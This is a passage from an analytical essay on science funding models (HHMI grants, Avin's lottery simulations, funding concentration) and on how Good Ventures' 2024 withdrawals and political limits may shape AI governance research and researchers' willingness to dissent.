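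*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of what happens when a funder openly allows such gambles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of medical research, supports scientists on much looser terms than the NIH does.

| | Howard Hughes | Typical NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | A person, who can change direction | A project with defined results |
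| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Early failure | The first review is fairly lenient | Renewal is much less likely |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Brief and of uneven quality |

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared these scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on ordinary grants. Because the two groups differed, the researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists in publications, funding, field and career stage.

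By this comparison, Howard Hughes support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. It also raised by 35 percent the number of papers that did worse than the least-cited paper the scientist had written before the appointment. Howard Hughes scientists moved to new topics more often, and the keywords on their papers were newer. A programme that had simply picked rising stars would have produced more highly cited papers, but there is no obvious reason why it would also have produced more poorly cited ones.

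Still, nobody assigned the scientists at random, and the matching could only use qualities that appear in the records. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave its scientists generous budgets and a prestigious title, and either could bring in citations. According to Nintil, a science and technology blog, the effect is probably too large to be true, and a programme for a small elite would probably not work as well on a larger scale.

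Juries of senior scientists chose both groups in the study, but the groups differed in how much freedom they had afterwards. The study is therefore better evidence for long, flexible grants than for letting one person choose whom to fund, though it is sometimes cited to show that bold individual funders do better than committees.

One finding supports having a second funder with different rules. The Howard Hughes scientists could still apply for NIH grants, and between 2003 and 2008 NIH panels gave their applications worse scores than the prize winners' applications, even though the Howard Hughes scientists had stronger records. They may have put less effort into applications they didn't badly need, or their projects may have become the kind NIH panels dislike, in which case they could pursue them only because another funder was paying.

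### A model with one central funder

Researchers can't easily rerun 50 years of science under different funders, so some philosophers use simulations. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* compares several ways one central funder might choose projects.

The model represents a research topic as a hilly landscape divided into squares. Each square is a possible project, with similar projects next to each other, and a square's height is the importance of what the project would discover. Scientists start on random squares and work there for two to seven years. When a grant ends, they try to move to the highest neighbouring square, but must compete with newcomers for funding.

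In Avin's model, the landscape of possible projects changes as scientists work. A finished project has no value left, because nobody needs to make the same discovery twice. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere. Avin tested five funding rules.

| Rule | Whom the funder supports |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The scientists on the highest squares |
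| Peer review | The scientists on the highest squares that are close enough to earlier work for anyone to judge |
| Lottery | Scientists chosen at random |
| Old hands only | Everyone who already has a grant, and nobody new |
| Triage | Half by peer review, half by a lottery among projects too unfamiliar to judge |

The peer review rule is meant to capture what Avin thinks is wrong with real panels. In the main version of the model, reviewers can judge a project only if it is within about two squares of existing work, so each scientist makes 21 squares visible. The simulation begins with one scientist for every 200 squares, which means reviewers can initially see at most about a tenth of the landscape (21 ÷ 200). They see more as scientists move to new squares, but they reject every project that is still out of sight, however important it might be.

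On large landscapes, where researchers could approach a topic in many different ways, the lottery and triage produced much more valuable knowledge than peer review. With all three kinds of change in the landscape, they did about as well as funding with perfect knowledge. Letting reviewers see farther across the landscape helped peer review catch up with the lottery, but triage still did better than peer review even when reviewers could see four or five squares away.

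The lottery's advantage over peer review therefore depends heavily on how short-sighted real reviewers are. Avin bases the two-square limit partly on the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, which he takes to show that scores drop sharply once more than 70 percent of a proposal's keywords are new. He appears to have misread the result. The experiment ranked proposals by novelty against one another, so a proposal at 70 percent was more novel than 70 percent of the others, and most of its content could still have been familiar. Real reviewers may see further than Avin's do, which would reduce or remove the lottery's advantage.

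The model also makes lotteries look better by treating all scientists as equally able. A real lottery would sometimes fund people who could not do the work. Funders that use lotteries often limit them for this reason, for example by drawing lots only among proposals that reviewers consider good and cannot tell apart.

Every version of the model has one funder, so it can't show whether two would do better. Adding a second that followed the same rule would probably change little, because Avin's peer reviewers already know everything that any scientist in the field has learned, and both funders would see the same part of the landscape. A second funder would help only if it knew about different work or disagreed about which projects were valuable. But the model gives each project a single agreed value, so it can't represent disagreement over whether extinction or wrongful benefit decisions matter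 most, which is a large part of the argument about AI governance.

Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, describes the models in this literature as fairly abstract, but some funders have tried lotteries anyway. *Mavericks and Lotteries* covers three programmes that now use them to encourage novel ideas, two in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. A lottery is attractive to a dominant funder that worries about its own blind spots, because running one requires no second organisation. But the funder would still decide who could enter, and a lottery restricted to proposals about catastrophic risk would add variety only within that subject.

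*Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* takes up Avin's model and considers a more radical alternative, baseline funding, which gives every researcher some money without a competition. Tenured professors' salaries already provide something similar.

### Concentrating money on fewer researchers

A separate group of studies examines whether science does better when funders concentrate money on an elite or spread it around. These studies concern the number of recipients, not the number of funders, though people sometimes cite them in arguments about dominant funders. One foundation could give small grants to 200 scholars with very different interests, or ten foundations could all support the same three think tanks.

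Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed this literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* In an article about the review for Research Professional News, they wrote that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had conceptual problems. They also noted that in Denmark the proportion of women was higher among researchers who received smaller amounts. If concentrating money changes who does research, it may also change what they study, but showing this would require separate evidence.

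*The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* bears more directly on the charge that concentrated funding narrows research, because it looks at topics. Using data on 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders, it links concentrated funding and "strategic" priority topics to less variety in what researchers study. Favoring certain people and subjects seems to have reduced variety here, as critics say it has in AI governance.

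But this happened in systems with many funders. If seven councils all decide that the same few topics are strategic, a researcher with another interest may be little better off than if there were only one council.

Concentrated funding can also become more concentrated over time. In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen compare two sets of Danish biomedical researchers in very different funding environments and describe them as caught in positive and negative feedback loops. A group that wins a large grant can hire staff, gather data and write a stronger application next time, while its rivals fall further behind. A funder that renews the strongest performers in AI governance could start the same process without intending to favour particular views.

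### What carries over to AI governance

The finding that transfers most easily is about the terms of grants. Howard Hughes appoints scientists for several years at a time, and if it decides not to renew, it keeps paying them for two more years while they look for other money. A researcher with seven years of income can risk offending people. GovAI's general support has come up for renewal much more often. Coefficient Giving could offer its established grantees terms similar to Howard Hughes's without waiting for another large funder to appear.

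Longer grants would be more likely to prolong support for unusual but wrong ideas in AI governance than in medicine. Capecchi's experiment was a gamble, but within four years everyone could see that it had worked. If a researcher argues that licensing AI models would make a catastrophe more likely, there may never be a time when everyone can see whether the argument was right. A funder that tolerates failure still needs some way to recognise it eventually.

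The evidence on individual discretion applies much better to some AI governance projects than to others. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that ARPA-E's approach suits research that has a clear mission and involves early-stage technologies. Equipment for verifying an AI treaty fits this description well, because a director can set a target and engineers can test whether a device meets it, whereas a legal scholar's argument about who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes does not fit. ARPA-E's record is therefore more relevant to Coefficient Giving's active grantmaking than to its support for independent scholarship.

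Nearly all these studies measure success by citations and patents, which would work badly in AI governance. People rarely patent policy ideas. In a small field, the people who cite a paper may also review its author's next proposal and depend on the same funder, so a paper could get few citations because it was bad or because it was unwelcome. A fairer test would be to ask people on both sides of a question, before the research begins, what result would change their minds, and then see whether it does.

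Anonymous review would also be hard to copy. The medical school could hide applicants' identities from the evaluators of 150 proposals, but an experienced reviewer of AI governance proposals could probably guess who wrote many of them.

The field may also be too small for a conventional trial. Suppose that panels fund 10 percent of heterodox proposals and single deciders fund 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need about

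(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² = 196

heterodox proposals for each method, or nearly 400 altogether. If one proposal in ten is heterodox, that means almost 4,000 proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders skim about 200 in a round, so the trial would need roughly 20 rounds.

A funder could learn more from fewer proposals by using both methods to judge the same ones, as ARPA-E in effect did. Coefficient Giving could ask three outsiders, including people who work on consumer protection or civil rights, to score each AI governance proposal it receives, while its staff decide as they do now. Within a few years it could count how often its staff backed a proposal the outsiders disliked, and how often its staff turned down one that an outsider was eager to fund.

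## Limits on what the funder tolerates

Good Ventures could refuse recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, so the staff could be unable to fund unusual research even if they were as open to it as their defenders say. According to Oliver Habryka, Good Ventures almost never refused until about 2023. In June 2024, it announced that it would support a narrower range of work.

### The 2024 withdrawals

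Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and that, by default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees. It apologised for any harm to them, said the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

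The foundation said it had expanded too quickly, without planning for the time and energy each new subject would take from its leaders. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It said this was its own decision, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum and apologised for not having anticipated the change. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes, and warned that his staff would be more constrained in what they could fund.

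Neither announcement listed the areas. The table draws on Berger's post, later statements by the funder and its staff, and what people in the affected fields reported.

| Area | What happened | Bearing on AI governance research |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally) | Good Ventures declined to enter the area | Direct, because the answer affects how the law should treat AI systems |
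| Conservative AI policy groups | Good Ventures declined some kinds of advocacy, though perhaps not as part of the June decision | Direct |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term prospects) | Good Ventures restricted its support | Partial, because some of this work concerns advanced AI |
| The rationalist community, which grew up around the web forum LessWrong | Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for it | Indirect, because many AI safety researchers discuss their work there |
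| Wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp | Good Ventures left, according to people in animal welfare | None |

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had partly changed its mind. The foundation was again open to recommendations on digital minds, after being closed to research on them for more than 15 months. It would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, since it could by then take many such projects to other donors.

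### What the 5 percent leaves out

Berger writes that Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50 percent in 2025, to more than $1 billion. Good Ventures therefore probably gave about $600 million of the 2024 total, and 5 percent of that is $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed only slightly more than this in its whole 2025 round.

The percentage also compares the cuts with everything Good Ventures funds, from malaria prevention to chicken welfare, so it doesn't show how much any one subject lost. A small subject might receive $1 million a year, $800,000 of it from Good Ventures. If the foundation left, its total giving would fall by about 0.1 percent, but the subject would lose 80 percent of its funding.

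The 5 percent figure also cannot include a subject the foundation had never entered. Berger described digital minds as a potential new area his staff had wanted to explore, so the decision not to fund it would have added almost nothing to the figure.

Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, said that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain ideas and communities, so that an organisation associated with one of them could not get money for any of its work, including work on AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem" but couldn't predict from a proposal which grants he would later regret, so he concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". If the policy worked as Habryka described, a group that studied both AI regulation and digital minds might have had to drop its work on digital minds to keep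 its funding for AI regulation.

### Reputation, time and trust

In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode, Habryka argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. Habryka says projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent them a written response.

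In the forum discussion of the 2024 announcement, Moskovitz had already objected that "PR risk" was too narrow an explanation. He also cited his limited energy, attention and political influence, and said he felt responsible for what his money funded. He did not want "to wake up anymore to somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" with his money.

Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where in 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many residents blamed the couple anyway. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker to make decisions without him. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants, and he thought they were right.

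The shortage of time is believable because, as Stanford PACS notes, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so any question that Open Philanthropy cannot settle goes to very few people. But a shortage of time can exclude more research than the donor's opinions do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff find 100 good projects. The donor would reject 10 after a careful look, and another 20 sound awkward at first but would be accepted after a conversation. If staff can have that conversation, 90 projects get funded. If they can't, and submit only projects that are obviously acceptable, 70 get funded, and 20 of the 30 lost projects are ones the donor would have been willing to fund.

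Unusual research is especially likely to be among those 20. In 2018, Karnofsky's 50/40/10 rule let program officers spend part of their budgets on ideas that the approvers did not fully understand. In 2024, Moskovitz wrote that he didn't "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement. The freedom that defenders describe therefore depends on the donor's continued confidence in the staff.

### Conservative AI policy groups

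The most important dispute for AI governance research concerns funding for conservative groups. Habryka alleged in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement in Democratic politics and said it pushed AI policy groups away from Republicans. He said he was piecing this together from things he had heard. He later added that he meant American politics, that Open Philanthropy did fund bipartisan groups, and that many of its staff would have liked to fund more work on the right.

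Another critic doubted that the bipartisan groups were very bipartisan. The critic suggested asking what share of a group's staff were Republicans, since a group of Democrats may have few Republican contacts and a shallow understanding of Republican ideas.

To test the claim, Habryka gave a chatbot a list of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had published in 2024. The chatbot found no grants to right-of-centre American think tanks and 11 for left-of-centre policy work, worth about 4 percent of the money. This is poor evidence, because the 11 included grants for housing construction, farm animal welfare and Korean foreign aid, and none was for AI policy. The published list also generally left out grants by other donors, and Open Philanthropy said it was sending many of the conservative groups to those donors.

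Muehlhauser described narrower limits. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were very different from what Habryka had alleged. Good Ventures also funded work that regularly involved Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships.

He added that money was not the main obstacle. His team considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and had looked for it for years. The donors it advised had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few proposals that seemed good enough. He noted that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, whether or not his organisation funded them.

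Habryka didn't believe this. He thought Muehlhauser's team had not met most of the people on the right who could do good work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices. Both could be correct. If conservatives expect the field's main funder to turn them down, few will spend years preparing to work in it, and the staff will then see few good proposals. A funder could test this by announcing a large fund for conservative AI policy work, with conservatives among the judges, and seeing who applies.

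Muehlhauser also wrote that the other donors decline most of his organisation's recommendations, although the groups it is trying to help often get funded in the end. Both can be true, because if staff take a project to three donors who each have an independent 30 percent chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is about 66 percent. The chance would have been much higher when Good Ventures accepted nearly everything its advisers recommended.

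In its post of 2 October 2025, a day after the announcement that Good Ventures would consider more of this work, Coefficient Giving still said that some conservative groups that might do influential and helpful work "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It added that right-of-centre groups benefit from having identifiably right-of-centre funders. A Republican senator's staff may well distrust a report paid for by a prominent Democratic donor. Defenders can fairly say that Good Ventures sometimes helps a conservative group by not funding it, though the group gains only if another funder does.

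On this evidence, Habryka's original claim was too strong, but Good Ventures did have a political limit. Muehlhauser's first post did not mention it, saying only that his team recommended conservative projects to "several funders". He explained Good Ventures' position after a reader asked why he had not named it. The reader did not object to a donor declining work that conflicted with its values, but thought a funder this large should say so clearly, because people choose careers partly based on what it will support.

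The limit could affect which questions researchers ask as well as which policies they recommend. Conservative scholars might be more likely to study whether courts could handle AI harms without a new agency, or how a licensing office might abuse its power. Left-leaning scholars may be less inclined to start with these questions, though some do study them.

### Whether researchers think dissent is safe

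Researchers may also avoid work they expect the funder to dislike. The evidence for this is mostly testimony, much of it from people with grievances.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper about the study of existential risk. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, built contested moral values into its analysis and could lead to conclusions that made catastrophe more likely. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree.

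In a post that shares the paper's title, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer (2021) says that some senior scholars tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They told Cremer and Kemp privately that people who criticized effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves. Cremer did not know whether the fears were justified, and did not name the scholars, so outsiders cannot check the account.

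Funders quickly tried to reassure the pair. A reply on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted it would be angry did not speak for it, and that discouraging such criticism could do substantial harm. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within effective altruism, said the organisation was interested in funding critiques. Someone about to start a job at Open Philanthropy pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the pair worked, had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, and was very unlikely to lose that funding over a single paper. The other worked at a Cambridge centre that did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

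Defenders can add that some reviewers may simply have thought the paper was bad. One reader complained that it covered too many subjects and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. A colleague who agrees might find it easier to mention the funders than to call the work weak.

Cremer agreed that there was too little evidence to justify the scholars' fears, and said that personal experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. But some people who believed the threat was real had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding, and they acted on that belief. A tolerant funder can't easily prevent this, because it may never hear about a paper that a supervisor talked someone out of writing.

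An animal welfare researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities described a similar problem. The researcher felt free to say that research on wild animals deserved funding, but had to overcome many hurdles at work to say the opposite, which might have threatened the organisation's income. This pressure came from the researcher's employer rather than a funder. In the meetings Lewars reported, grantees were also trying to anticipate Coefficient Giving's views when they asked what it would think. Neither account shows that the funder would have punished anyone.

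Habryka's guess that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz is riskier than criticising Open Philanthropy deserves similar caution. Good Ventures had stopped funding his organisation, and he believed that its grants did more harm than good overall. Moskovitz's later support for Lightcone Commons is also evidence against a lasting grudge.

Even so, Moskovitz partly accepted the complaint. Relying on Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, he wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. His admission is stronger evidence than the guess, because he had no obvious reason to make it, but it doesn't show how common the effect was or whether it changed anyone's research.

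The reassurances of 2021 are also less useful than they were, because they came from people who advised on grants. These advisers could promise not to hold a paper against its authors when recommending grants, but they could not promise that Good Ventures would accept their recommendations. An anonymous survey could ask AI governance researchers whether they have dropped or softened work for fear of losing money, and whether they feared the adviser's reaction or the donor's. If tenured professors reported this much less often than people at think tanks, dependence on grants would seem to be part of the cause.

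### When no other large funder can step in

Every donor refuses to fund some things, and Moskovitz and Tuna are entitled to choose what they support, but the effects of their choices depend on who else funds the same groups. If a group gets 80 percent of its money from Good Ventures, as Todd thought many did, and Good Ventures leaves, the other donors must give five times as much as before to make up the loss. If two large funders had each provided 40 percent and one left, the remaining donors would have to give only about two-thirds more.

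Moskovitz defended himself in much the same way, writing that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources" and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. He said he supported other donors funding the areas he had left. He had thought the field was gaining a second large funder when the FTX Future Fund appeared, and began to worry about concentration again when the fund collapsed.

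Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for some of the shortage. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give to the same causes. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged both, and that when he asked for money to develop Lightspeed, they turned him down after six months without asking what it would cost. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that the staff might have discouraged Habryka. Another participant thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, who already gave through these programmes, to pay for them. This is one applicant's account, but if it is accurate, Open Philanthropy missed a fairly cheap chance to make its main donor's refusals matter less.

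The claims of tolerance are therefore better supported for Open Philanthropy's staff, who gave advice, than for Good Ventures, which provided the money. The staff publicly welcomed criticism, told Good Ventures about projects it might not like, and looked for other donors when it refused. But between June 2024 and October 2025, a researcher who wanted to study the moral status of AI systems could have had the staff's full support and still needed to find funding elsewhere.

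Other donors have grown since then, so a refusal by Good Ventures should do less damage in 2026 than it did in 2024. Coefficient Giving could reduce the damage further by publishing a current list of the subjects and kinds of group that Good Ventures will not fund. Moskovitz didn't give such details in 2024 because every explanation gave people something else to attack. A list would probably start more arguments, but it would also show other donors where their money is most needed, and might stop researchers from avoiding subjects that Good Ventures would fund.
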